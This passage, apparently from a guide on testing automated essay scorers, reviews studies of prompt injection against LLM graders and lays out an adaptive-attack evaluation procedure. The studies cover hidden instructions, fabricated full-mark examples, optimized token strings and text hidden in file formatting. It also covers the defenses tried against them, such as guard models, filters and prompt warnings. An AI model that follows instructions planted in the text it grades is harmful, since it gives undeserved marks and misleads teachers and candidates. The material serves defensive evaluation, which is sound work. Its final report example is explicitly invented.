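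The evaluator should report how far the scorer's score exceeds the readers' score at each step, as well as the slopes. A scorer that gave every version one point too many would have the same slope as the readers but would still score an empty essay too high.

A shallow machine slope can also come from the general compression of marks that the Cambridge and Cardiff studies found. To check for this, the evaluator can damage another feature of the essays, such as grammar, in steps. Suppose each step of added errors lowers human marks by 0.50 points and machine marks by 0.30. The machine's response is then 60% as large as the human response for errors, but only 11% as large for evidence (0.07 ÷ 0.65). Compression alone would have reduced both responses by roughly the same proportion.

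Even when marking blind, raters may suspect that a machine wrote the emptier versions and mark them down for that, which would make the human slope too steep. To check for this, the evaluator could ask raters to guess whether a machine wrote each essay after they have marked it, then compare the slopes for essays that attracted suspicion and essays that didn't.

The test treats evidence as either present or absent, but a language model can easily invent a convincing statistic. Adding versions with false evidence would show whether the machine or the readers can distinguish it from real evidence.

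### When human readers reward empty prose too

Human readers might do badly on this test too. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyzes the marks that three university students of Korean language and literature gave to six essays by school students and 24 by language models. On a 100-point rubric, the models' essays averaged 71.79 and the school students' essays 53.44. Correct spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 44.7% of the 18.35-point gap. The school students' essays had the highest average for creative content, although the readers agreed poorly on that criterion.

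The readers also gave the models' essays about two points more for sufficient evidence, so they didn't consider those essays empty. The study is small, and its readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models. Teachers in a large 2023 study by Herbold and colleagues, which Park and Han cite, rated ChatGPT's essays above those of non-native students, which is another sign that people reward polish.

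If the human marks in the content-removal test had fallen only from 5.0 to 4.7, the human slope would have been close to the machine's 0.07. By the raters' own standard, the scorer would then hardly be giving essays with little content too high a mark. A defender of the scorer could fairly say that it was built to reproduce human marks and does so.

However, the rubric defines what a test measures, not the habits of the average rater. The GRE's published criteria include compelling reasons or examples. A rater who gives a 5 to an essay with neither has misapplied them, and a scorer trained on such marks learns the same mistake. Two nearly flat slopes would therefore be a reason to retrain the raters, not to approve the scorer. The evaluator could have the raters list an essay's evidence before marking it, or mark evidence as a separate criterion. Training and experience seem to help, since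 the GRE's professional raters gave the models' essays lower scores than e-rater did.

This reply holds only if the rubric gives content enough weight. The rubric in Park and Han's study gives 40 points to content, 10 to organization and 50 to expression, while the official Korean framework behind it gives expression only 10 of 45. If an essay earned full marks for organization and expression but none for content, a machine applying the study's rubric correctly would give it 60 points, more than the average student essay gets.

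## Language models as graders and instructions hidden in answers

An empty essay can score well by exploiting what a grader rewards. If the grader is a large language model (LLM), a student can also try to change what it rewards by writing instructions to it in the answer, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. E-rater can't follow such instructions because it only counts features, and a fine-tuned transformer only turns the text into a number. An LLM grader receives the question, the rubric and the student's answer in one prompt, and its developers trained it to follow instructions. Even if the prompt labels the answer as the student's, the label is just more text, and the model may still follow an instruction inside the answer.

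Instructions inserted into real essays can raise their marks. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports a small experiment in which researchers added one instruction to 100 Estonian ninth-graders' essays. With no protection in its prompt, GPT-4.1 raised the mark of every essay, by 2 to 16 points on a 27-point scale and by 6.43 points on average.

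A human reader could give credit for an added sentence about the topic but not for an instruction to the grader, so the student deserves none of the points the instruction adds.

### Three classes of attack on five graders

Li and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of this attack on student work, in which attackers see only final scores. The study covers 30 questions in artificial intelligence, chemistry, general science and essay writing, with 100 real student responses to each. Apparently only one question asked for an essay, of 150 to 550 words. The graders were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

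The researchers tried three classes of attack. In the first, they wrote short instructions by hand, without any feedback from a grader. In the second, another language model wrote an instruction and revised it according to the scores it earned on practice questions. The third imitates the marked examples that teachers often put in the prompt to show the grader the standard. It gives 32 invented examples in which answers get full marks whatever their quality, and it contains no direct instruction.

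On average, 56.9% of attacks raised the mark, and the fabricated examples were the most effective class overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model. The hand-written and automated attacks each raised fewer than 10% of the marks it gave on every set of questions, and on some sets they lowered its average mark by up to 7.5% of the scale. But the fabricated examples raised 72% of its essay marks and increased its average essay mark by 15% of the scale.

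Li and colleagues counted any rise in the score as a success, so the success rate has to be read beside the average gain. GPT-5 mini's marks for essays, on a scale from 0 to 3, show how different the two can be:

| Attack | Essays that gained | Average gain, share of scale | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written instructions | 99% | 43% | 1.28 |
| Fabricated examples | 92% | 13% | 0.38 |
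| Automated instructions | 28% | 1% | 0.04 |

Hand-written instructions and fabricated examples had similar success rates, but the instructions gained more than three times as many points. The automated attack's 28% success rate is even less informative, because its average gain was only 0.04 points. If every change was one whole point, about 24% of the essays lost a point. LLM graders often give the same essay different marks on different runs, so many of the attack's successes may be ordinary variation. An evaluator could check this by grading the same essays twice without an attack and counting how many marks rise.

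The automated attack may have done badly because the attacking model received only a score, from which it could tell that an attempt had failed but not why. In other uses of this method, the attacking model receives the target's full reply and can infer the reason.

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defense is to add a warning to the grader's instructions. Li and colleagues tested three warnings, separately and together: one marks the student's answer as untrusted text, one lists common tricks to ignore, and one restates the rubric at the end. The warnings changed marks on honest answers by less than 1%. They made attacks using hand-written instructions or fabricated examples less effective, but the success rate stayed above 30% for most graders, though not for Claude.

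The position of the warning may matter. Li and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in Qwen3-4B. A warning placed before the student's answer cut the attention on a hand-written instruction by 54.5%, while warnings placed after the answer cut it by 28% and 32%. They suggest that an early warning works better because it affects how the model first interprets the answer. But the warnings also differed in wording, and less attention to an instruction doesn't guarantee a correct mark.

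Besides warning the model, a related method changes the form of the untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which this method cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. These figures come from uses of language models other than grading. According to the study, an attacker who knows a fixed scheme for marking the untrusted text can imitate it.

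### Guard models

A guard model is an anomaly filter for instructions. It checks each answer before the grader receives it and rejects those that seem to contain an attack. Li and colleagues used existing guard models without further training. The two best, PIGuard and OSS-Guard, had the following recall, the share of attacked answers that they caught:

| Attack | PIGuard, all questions | PIGuard, essays | OSS-Guard, all questions |
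|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written instructions | 0.939 | 0.75 | 0.958 |
| Automated instructions | 0.880 | 0.74 | 0.065 |
| Fabricated examples | 0.781 | 0.74 | 0.033 |

(The essay figures are for attacks on GPT-5 mini and are similar for the other graders.)

OSS-Guard was slightly better than PIGuard on hand-written instructions, which resemble well-known attacks, but nearly useless on the other attacks. A developer who tested both guards only on well-known attacks could have wrongly chosen OSS-Guard. Llama Guard, a general safety filter for chatbots, caught none of the automated or fabricated-example attacks.

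Li and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the guards' unfamiliarity with new kinds of attack. That fits the results on short answers, where PIGuard caught every hand-written instruction but only about half of the fabricated examples on the general science questions. The essay results don't fit, because PIGuard missed about a quarter of the attacks in every class, including the most familiar. The study doesn't explain why. It also seems to have used only one essay question, so the miss rate could be quite different on another.

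To compare the two defenses, the researchers gave each flagged answer the mark it had received before the attack. The results for fabricated examples were:

| Grader | Success with warnings | Average gain | Success with PIGuard | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 72.8% | 11.9% | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 20.7% | 23.0% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 6.1% |
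| Qwen3-4B | 84.4% | 40.0% | 16.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 29.7% | 18.2% | 5.1% |

The guard was the much better defense for every grader, though between 15% and 23% of these attacks still succeeded. The average gains look small partly because they include the attacks that the guard stopped. A student whose text gets through may gain far more. With GPT-5 mini, for example, the average gain was 4.0% of the scale, but only 14.8% of answers received higher marks. If no other marks changed, those answers gained about 27% of the scale on average.

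Assuming that flagged answers get their original marks back is fair if a person marks every one, but too generous if the software has to remove the attack and grade what is left.

The guard's false flags should cause less trouble than those of a detector of machine-written text, because a reader can usually see at once whether an essay contains an instruction to the grader. The share of its flags that are right depends on how common the attack is. There appears to be no estimate for student essays, but Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that at least 1% of resumes on a popular hiring platform contained hidden instructions. PIGuard's precision on essays implies a false-flag rate of about 0.6%, so if 1% of 100,000 essays contained hidden instructions, it would flag 750 of those 1,000 essays and about 590 of the others. Just over half of its flags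 would be right, and 250 attacked essays would reach the grader.

### What the guard has not faced

None of Li and colleagues' attackers tried to get past the guard. The program behind the automated attack got feedback from Gemini 3 Flash with no defense in place, and the researchers then tested the finished instruction on all five graders and added the defenses. The 15% to 23% result therefore doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by revising the text until the guard let it through.

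Such an attacker would not need access to the exam. PIGuard is an off-the-shelf model, so a coach who suspected that a testing company used it could run a copy at home and discard failed attacks before any student took the exam. If each new version of an attack had an independent 22% chance of passing, roughly PIGuard's miss rate for fabricated examples, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.78^10, or about 92%. The real chance would be lower because the versions would resemble one another, and one that passed would still have to raise the mark. In a broader test of language models as judges, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) found that an attack that searched for effective text beat a fixed instruction on four of five models, with a success rate of up to 73.8%.

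A length limit is a simpler check that might stop the strongest attack in its present form. The attack's thirty-two invented examples, each with a question and a written justification for the mark, are probably much longer than a 550-word essay. A limit would catch many such responses, and few candidates could type that much from memory in a supervised exam. Li and colleagues didn't test a length limit, or how well the attack works with fewer examples.

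They did add an output guard that searched the grader's explanation for remarks about following new instructions, which often appeared when an attack succeeded. Other studies suggest that this sign is unreliable. Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Is Fooled*, designed their instructions to leave no trace in the explanation. Several chatbots then justified the inflated grade convincingly, although DeepSeek and Grok sometimes gave a failing answer a high grade with a comment describing its serious faults. A check for mismatches between comment and grade would catch those contradictory comments but miss the convincing justifications.

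### Results from other graders

In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked seven open models that graded short answers as correct or incorrect. Language models had written the "student" answers in four of the five data sets. Role-play instructions produced the verdict the attackers wanted in 38% to 49% of cases on average, depending on the data set, compared with 15% to 28% for strings of text optimized using the model's internals.

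The later paper criticizes this work for measuring success only by lost grading accuracy and for assuming access that students don't have. The first criticism is only partly fair, because *GradingAttack* counts how often the grader gives the targeted verdict. It also uses a second score that is higher for attacks that leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged, since those are harder to notice. Still, some of the targeted verdicts marked correct answers as incorrect, which wouldn't help a student trying to raise their own grade.

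The criticism about access is sound, because almost no student can optimize text using the model's internals, and the role-play instructions worked best in parts of the prompt that a student can't edit. On one set of mathematics problems, the instructions succeeded 49% of the time in the best of those positions but only 15% to 30% of the time next to the student's answer, which is the relevant range for an exam.

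Milani and colleagues tested a more realistic situation, in which a teacher pastes exam answers into a chatbot. They used 32 real answers and the August 2025 versions of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. They also defined success more strictly, requiring the grade to cross a chosen threshold, either the pass mark or the start of the top band. When the teacher submitted one answer at a time, every attack succeeded on every chatbot. Attacks aimed at the top band gained an average of 3.8 to 5.6 points out of 12. When the teacher submitted all the answers together, 9% to 63% of those attacks succeeded, depending on the chatbot. The researchers had refined the hidden instructions in preliminary trials, which may partly explain the high rates.

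More capable models have been much less affected by such instructions. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 grading trials on 72 university students' papers and 72 research papers, including versions without an attack for comparison. Instructions to award full marks hardly changed the scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable in some conditions, with gains of more than 10 percentage points on the longer papers. Across these three model families, the average gain was 2.6 points out of 100. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave nearly 20 points more.

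This result and the 56.9% are compatible. Four of Li and colleagues' five graders were small or low-cost models, which a company with millions of essays to mark has a reason to choose. A success rate that counts any rise also looks worse than an average gain. And Wanjura and colleagues tried only plain instructions, not the fabricated examples that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found that the effect depended on the instruction's wording and position, and that a position that worked against one model could fail against another, so an attacker who can experiment would probably do better than their averages suggest.

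The models that resisted hidden instructions rarely mentioned them in their output. The more capable ones did so in only 1.4% of trials, so a teacher can't assume that no student tried just because the grader's output doesn't mention an attempt.

The pattern is similar in peer review, where *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that hidden instructions greatly raised several models' scores for weak research papers but had much less effect on GPT-5.4. There appears to be no published test on student answers since Li and colleagues' study of June 2026, so how well the newest models resist this attack when grading is unknown. A scorer that resists padding may still follow hidden instructions. Walsh and Ivan's LLM-based system gave no credit for restating the scenario, but they didn't try adding instructions.

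### Cleaning the answer before grading

Instead of rejecting a suspicious answer, a defense can try to remove the attack and grade the rest. Anghel, Craciun and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyEval*, trained a small language model to do this and placed it in front of an unchanged grader, Mistral 7B. They tested it on 428 real short answers from courses in machine learning and computer networking. On a scale from 1 to 10, the results were:

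| Attack | Average gain, unfiltered | Average gain, filtered | Gained 2+ points, unfiltered | Gained 2+ points, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False marking policy | 2.15 | −0.39 | 53.9% | 27.0% |
| Instruction hidden in markup | 1.31 | 0.00 | 44.2% | 31.1% |
| Direct demand | 1.15 | 0.18 | 41.5% | 35.9% |
| Role-play | 0.34 | 0.02 | 33.2% | 34.7% |

The filter cut the average gain across all the attacks from 1.23 points to −0.05, but between 27% and 36% of attacked answers still gained at least two points. Large losses on other answers canceled out those gains in the average. For a student who expects to fail, a roughly one-in-three chance of at least two extra points may be worth the risk of losing some.

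Even this partial protection may not extend to new attacks, because the filter's training examples came from the same two exams and contained the same four kinds of attack as the test. Tamber and colleagues' results for inserted sentences suggest that adversarial training against other tricks may not help much either.

### Hidden instructions and empty essays

A hidden instruction can be a more powerful attack than an empty essay, but it is easier for people to deal with. Any reader can see that a sentence addresses the grader, and no exam board has to debate whether that is allowed. An empty essay breaks no rule, and readers may disagree about how little it contains.

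However, a teacher doesn't always see all the text the model receives. Milani and colleagues point out that ordinary word-processor formatting can hide text on the page while leaving it in the file. An exam system can prevent this mismatch by accepting only plain text or by showing human readers exactly the text that goes to the model.

The two problems also need different software. Defenses against prompt injection generally assume that the attack arrives as an instruction, so they largely miss misleading content that contains no instruction, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*. But the paper also cites a test of such content in which false comments that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. An empty essay can score well without the grader believing a false claim if the grader gives too much credit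 for fluent prose, and even a guard model that worked perfectly would pass it.

Adding a visible instruction is also riskier for the student than submitting an empty essay. If people read a random 10% of essays, each has a one-in-ten chance of being read, but the instruction is proof of cheating, while the empty essay would only get the mark it deserves.

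## Running a test in which the attacker adapts

An evaluator has to let people keep revising their texts to find out whether a guard model, a coherence model or a retrained scorer holds up when they do. Researchers who study image classifiers have the most experience with such tests, because many defenses in their field looked strong when published but failed soon afterward.

### Where the method comes from

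An image classifier may mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the picture that are too small for a person to see. Most attack programs find such changes by following the gradient, a calculation of which small changes would increase the classifier's error fastest. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports new tests of nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference. Seven of them depended on making the gradient useless. This stopped the standard programs from finding images that fooled the classifier, but such images still existed, and attacks designed for each defense beat six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and for one of them the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims, which shows that a defense can withstand a test of this kind.

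An essay filter can make a scoring system look more secure than it is if it withholds the score of every text it flags. Attackers then can't tell which revisions brought them closer to beating the system, so their search may stall even though a text that would succeed is within reach.

By 2020, nearly all new image defenses came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still weakened all thirteen defenses they chose from major conferences. Developers had often tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defense. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and many focused on the one or two most important components of a defense. An attacker facing an essay scorer with three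 filters could similarly work out which filter stops the text and focus on that one.

It now looks slightly too strong to conclude, as Tramèr and colleagues did, that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each defense needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defense from earlier techniques. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful attacks than the best existing tool, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Stronger adaptive attacks have also defeated many defenses for language models, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

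The test procedure is easier to apply to essay scorers than the failure rates are. The image attackers usually had full access to the network and could adjust every pixel, while a student has to write sentences, so these results don't predict how often essay defenses fail.

### The procedure

An adaptive test of an essay scorer has seven steps:

1. Freeze the scorer and its defense together.
2. Declare the attacker's knowledge, feedback, tries and help, and the gain that will count as success.
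3. Collect weak essays that trained raters have already marked.
4. Let writers, a language model or both revise the essays against the complete system, within the declared number of tries.
5. Have raters mark the results without knowing which essays are attacks.
6. Repair the defense.
7. Attack again, with attackers who know about the repair.

Freezing the system means fixing its thresholds, any instructions to a language model, and the rules for sending essays to people. If a developer adjusts a threshold halfway through the test, the attacker's early and late attempts are made against different systems. A model that runs on another company's servers may change without notice, so the evaluator should have the system score the same few honest essays at the start and end of the test to check for changes.

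The attackers need the working system, not just a description of it. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the team that re-tested the 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

The declared attacker should normally know how the defense works. The same guide allows part of the defense to stay secret only if the developer can easily replace that secret and nobody can extract it by using the system. The word limit in a length check fails the second condition. Someone who learns after each try whether the filter flagged the text can halve the range of possible limits every time, so ten tries are enough to find any limit between 1 and 1,000 words. The random choice of essays for human review meets both conditions, because the company can draw a new sample for every exam.

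Weak essays make good starting points because their scores have room to rise undeservedly. They should answer several different exam questions, and attackers should also be allowed to write essays from scratch.

During the attack, the evaluator saves every version along with its score or flag. After 1, 5, 10 and 20 tries, the attackers should name the version they would submit. Raters then mark those versions, mixed with honest essays of all levels, and no rater sees two versions of the same essay.

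Resubmitting the old texts after the repair shows only whether the developer fixed the known cases. A new attack, unlike a test on a held-out strategy, lets the attackers respond to the repaired system. It needs new starting essays and preferably some new attackers.

### Checking that the attackers really tried

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists checks that help distinguish a strong defense from weak attackers. Adapted to essays, the main ones are:

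| What should happen | What it suggests if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| More tries never lower the success rate | The attackers use their extra tries badly |
| Doubling the tries adds few successes | The limit on tries makes the defense look stronger than it is |
| Attackers who know the defense do at least as well as those who don't | The informed attackers missed something |
| Revision guided by scores beats random revision | The attackers aren't learning from the feedback |
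| The same attackers succeed when the defense is off | They are too weak to test it |

More tries can't make a competent attacker worse off, because someone with ten tries can always submit the version from the fifth. If attackers do slightly worse with more tries, that may be chance, since they don't see the human marks, but a clear drop means something is wrong with the test. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a case from image recognition, where a 100-step attack did less damage than a single-step attack in the published test of a defense called Sabre. Its developers should have recognized from this result that the test was faulty. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defense.

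A low limit on the attacker's tries made the text-scoring models that Tamber and colleagues tested look more robust than they were. If the limit reflects a real restriction, such as the number of practice essays a student can submit, the result is still valid, but only for attackers under that restriction.

One of the guide's checks has to be adapted for essays. An attacker who may change anything in an image should always succeed, for example by replacing a cat with a dog. This doesn't work for essays, because an attacker with the same freedom could write an excellent essay, which would deserve its mark. Testers can instead try the attack on a deliberately bad scorer, such as a program that only counts words. If the attackers can't get an undeserved mark from that program, their failure against the real system isn't evidence that its defenses work.

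The per-essay calculation applies to different attackers as well as different alterations. Suppose writers beat the system on 20 of 100 essays and a language model beats it on 25, with 10 essays in common. Someone with both kinds of help could succeed on 35 essays, so 20% and 25% both understate the weakness.

For defenses that reject some inputs, the guide suggests plotting the trade-off at every possible threshold. For an essay filter, the plot would compare the share of gamed essays it catches with the share of honest essays it wrongly flags. But using the same gamed essays at every threshold makes the filter look better than it is, because attackers facing a stricter filter would write different essays. A company should therefore run a new attack at each threshold it is seriously considering.

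These checks can expose a weak test but can't prove that a test was thorough. The guide warns that a useless defense could satisfy all of its recommendations.

### Searches against short-answer graders

A few researchers have searched for texts that beat a grader, though mostly without any defense in place. Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020), in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, looked for short phrases that would make a grader accept a wrong answer when added to the start of the answer. The grader used BERT and was trained on marked science answers. The search program had full access to the model and tried a few thousand phrases on 1,227 wrong answers about electricity from a different data set. The researchers then tested the 20 best phrases on science answers and reported the most successful ones. They also tried phrases from the search on a second copy of the grader,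 trained in the same way.

The gamed-acceptance rates, with the best phrase for each row and grader, were:

| Wrong answers | Grader used in the search, before | After | Second grader, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers to familiar questions | 12.4% | 21.3% | 17.7% | 32.5% |
| Answers to new questions | 27.4% | 37.5% | 27.2% | 50.0% |
| Answers in new subject areas | 22.0% | 37.1% | 29.0% | 46.1% |

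If a scorer accepts 37.5% of wrong answers, a student who knows only 20% of the answers could pass an exam with a 50% pass mark, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.50. If it accepts 50%, a student who knows none of the answers could pass. Filighera and colleagues add that many of the wrong answers that gained credit were at least vaguely related to the topic.

The figures for the second grader overstate how well an attack would transfer to a secret system. The researchers chose the best phrases for that grader after seeing its results, which an attacker with a single try couldn't do. On new questions, the phrase that worked best on the first grader didn't help on the second, which accepted 97 wrong answers with the phrase and 100 without it. An attacker would have to try several phrases on the real grader to find a good one.

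No people judged the altered answers. A teacher who saw the same odd phrase at the start of every answer would probably notice it.

In *Fooling it* (2020), the same researchers had 24 students in a university course search for mistakes in a similar grader, which they could query as often as they liked for one week. The students knew it used BERT but saw only whether it marked each answer correct, incorrect or contradictory. They could earn bonus points for reporting interesting mistakes. The study analyzes 619 of the 620 submissions, leaving out one that tried to run code on the server.

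The grader accepted 44 of the 328 incorrect answers, or 13.4%. Filighera and colleagues call this a lower bound on what students can do, because students typically stopped submitting incorrect answers once they had found a reliable trick. But the grader in the other study accepted a similar share, 12.4%, of ordinary wrong answers to familiar questions, so it is hard to tell how much the students' efforts added. The share of students who eventually found a working trick would be more informative. Of the 14 students who commented on the grader, six reported that it accepted answers containing the right words regardless of order or grammar.

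The students also labeled their own answers as right or wrong, so nobody independent confirmed that the 44 were wrong. They were looking for right answers the grader would reject as well as wrong answers it would accept. The grader rejected about half of the answers the students considered correct, which is a more serious fault for honest candidates than the one the study set out to find.

A later attack by Filighera's group tries to avoid odd-looking text by inserting adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers where they sound natural. It doesn't need access to the grader's internals. Silveira and colleagues report that it changed between 8% and 22% of "incorrect" verdicts to "correct" on graders built on BERT and T5, another transformer. People found the altered answers less natural but not more suspicious. A human reader looking for signs of cheating might therefore miss this attack, though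 one who checked the answer would still mark it wrong.

### A search against an essay grader

Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, attacked an essay grader that used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its instructions included a rubric and sample essays from ASAP. It also had two common defenses against hidden instructions: markers showing where the student's essay began and ended, and a reminder of the task after the essay.

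The researchers had full access to the model. They found that its internal activity predicted its final mark with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 as soon as it had processed the essay, before it wrote any assessment. A program then searched for a string of 20 tokens that would push this activity toward the pattern associated with top marks. The search ran for 1,000 rounds from each of ten random starting points, and the researchers shortened and kept the best three strings.

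All three raised marks on exam questions and grading instructions that the search had not used. The best one also worked on several other models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, though it tended to help less on the larger model of each family. It consistently raised the marks of essays that already scored fairly high but sometimes lowered those of weak ones, so the students with the most reason to cheat could lose marks by using it. The paper charts the score gains but does not count how many attempts succeeded.

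The markers and the reminder didn't stop the attack, but both were in place when the program searched for its strings, so it had already adapted to them. No human readers took part. The strings look like garbled commands, and anyone who read the essay would notice them.

Yamamura and Ganguli then traced much of the effect to a single word with a special role in the format of the model's training conversations. They trained two versions of the model on about two million conversations, one with the usual format and one with a unique symbol in place of the word. The three strings were far less effective on the second version.

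That result supports their explanation, but it doesn't establish that the repaired model is safer. The strings came from a search against the unrepaired model, where that word had proved useful. A new search against the repaired model might have found another weakness, but the researchers leave that experiment to later work.

### What repeated tries do to a small risk

A low success rate per try can become a high one over many tries. If each try has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 is:

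1 − 0.95^20 = 1 − 0.36 = 64%

Real tries are rarely independent. Every attack may fail on some essays, which makes repetition less useful. Suppose the chance per try is 10% for half of the essays and zero for the other half. The average is still 5%, but 20 tries succeed on only 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20), or 44%, of the essays. Repetition becomes more useful if the attacker learns. If the chance per try rises from 5% to 10% after the tenth try, 20 tries succeed on 1 − 0.95^10 × 0.9^10, or 79%, of the essays. Because the same first-try rate can lead to such different results, an evaluator should measure success after each number of tries instead of calculating it from that rate.

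A supervised exam allows one submission, so an untested trick with a 5% chance of working gets only one try. But a coach can look for tricks on a practice tool before the exam. If the coach has a 64% chance of finding one that works there, and such a trick works on a new exam question 30% of the time, the candidate's chance of success is 0.64 × 0.30, or 19%. To measure this, the evaluator can let attackers practice on some questions and then have them write one essay on a new question without feedback.

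Small tests also leave room for luck. Suppose 100 independent trials produce no success. If the true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The usual 95% confidence limit is therefore 3%, not zero. With one success, the limit is the value of p that satisfies:

(1 − p)^100 + 100 × p × (1 − p)^99 = 0.05

The upper limit on the true rate is 4.7% with one success in 100 trials and about 6% with two. A company that wants to be confident that the true rate is below 5% can therefore accept at most one success in 100 trials.

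A test that gives each attacker one try can understate the risk from an attacker who gets many. If 100 attackers each made a single try and all failed, the true success rate per try could still be 3%, which would give an attacker a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. To judge an attacker who gets 20 tries, the evaluator needs 100 essays with 20 tries on each, counting each essay as one trial.

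Even then, the essays aren't fully independent if the same few people attack all of them, because a weakness that none of them thought of will stay hidden on every essay. The limits also don't cover attackers more skilled than the ones in the test. More trials of the same kind don't solve this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an attacker deliberately looking for it might find it quickly.

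### A completed report

In an invented example, a company has a transformer-based scorer, backed by a coherence model and an anomaly filter, that marks essays from 1 to 6. The company decides in advance that the system may overscore no more than 5% of gamed essays by a point or more. Its developers start by applying a fixed set of five alterations to each of 100 weak essays. Raters then mark the altered texts.

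| Alteration | Essays flagged | Essays overscored by 1 point or more |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay repeated | 100 | 0 |
| Sentences shuffled | 91 | 0 |
| Essay replaced with generated nonsense | 99 | 0 |
| Rare synonyms swapped in | 21 | 0 |
| Words from the question added | 34 | 1 |

The system overscores one of the 500 altered texts. Even an attacker who picked the best of the five alterations for every essay would succeed on only one essay in 100, so the system passes. The company then runs an adaptive test on the same frozen system and fills in a report:

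| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Ten paid writers with a language model, who know how the defense works but not the model's weights |
| Feedback | The mark, or a notice that the filter flagged the text |
| Starting texts | 100 essays on ten questions, each with a human mark of 2 |
| Tries | 20 per essay |
| Definition of success | No flag, and a machine mark at least 1 point above the average of two new blind human marks |
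| Success curve | 4 essays after 1 try, 17 after 5, 31 after 10, 46 after 20 |
| Check with 40 tries | 51 essays |
| Check with the defense off | 78 essays after 20 tries |
| Average machine mark | 2.1 before the attack, 3.5 after |
| Average human mark | 2.0 before, 2.5 after |
| Score gain over human rating | 0.1 points before, 1.0 after |
| One essay on a new question, without feedback | 18 successes in 100 |
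| False-flag rate | 12 of 1,000 honest essays (1.2%) |
| QWK on honest essays | 0.81 with the defense, 0.82 without |
| Old attacks after repair | 5 of the 46 still succeed |
| New attack after repair | 33 of 100 new essays |
| Honest essays after repair | False-flag rate 2.1%, QWK 0.80 |

The system, which passed the earlier test with one successful attack in 100, fails this one with 46. Most of the successful texts restated a few points in fresh wording, which none of the five alterations had done. The attackers succeeded on only four essays on their first try, so a test without feedback would have missed most of the weakness.

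The machine's marks rose by an average of 1.4 points and the human marks by 0.5, so about a third of the gain was deserved. The two checks suggest the test was reasonable. Doubling the tries added only five essays, and the same writers did much better with the defense off, which also means the defense stopped some attacks. The result for a single essay on a new question is the most relevant to a supervised exam, and at 18% it is still far above the company's limit.

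The developers repaired the system by retraining the scorer on the successful texts with their human marks and making the filter stricter. If they had only resubmitted the old texts, they would have reported a drop from 46 successes to 5, but the new attack succeeded on 33 essays. With 100 essays in each round, the difference between 46 and 33 has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance alone could almost account for it. The number of honest essays flagged rose from 12 to 21 per 1,000, an increase that the company can't yet justify by any clear gain in security.
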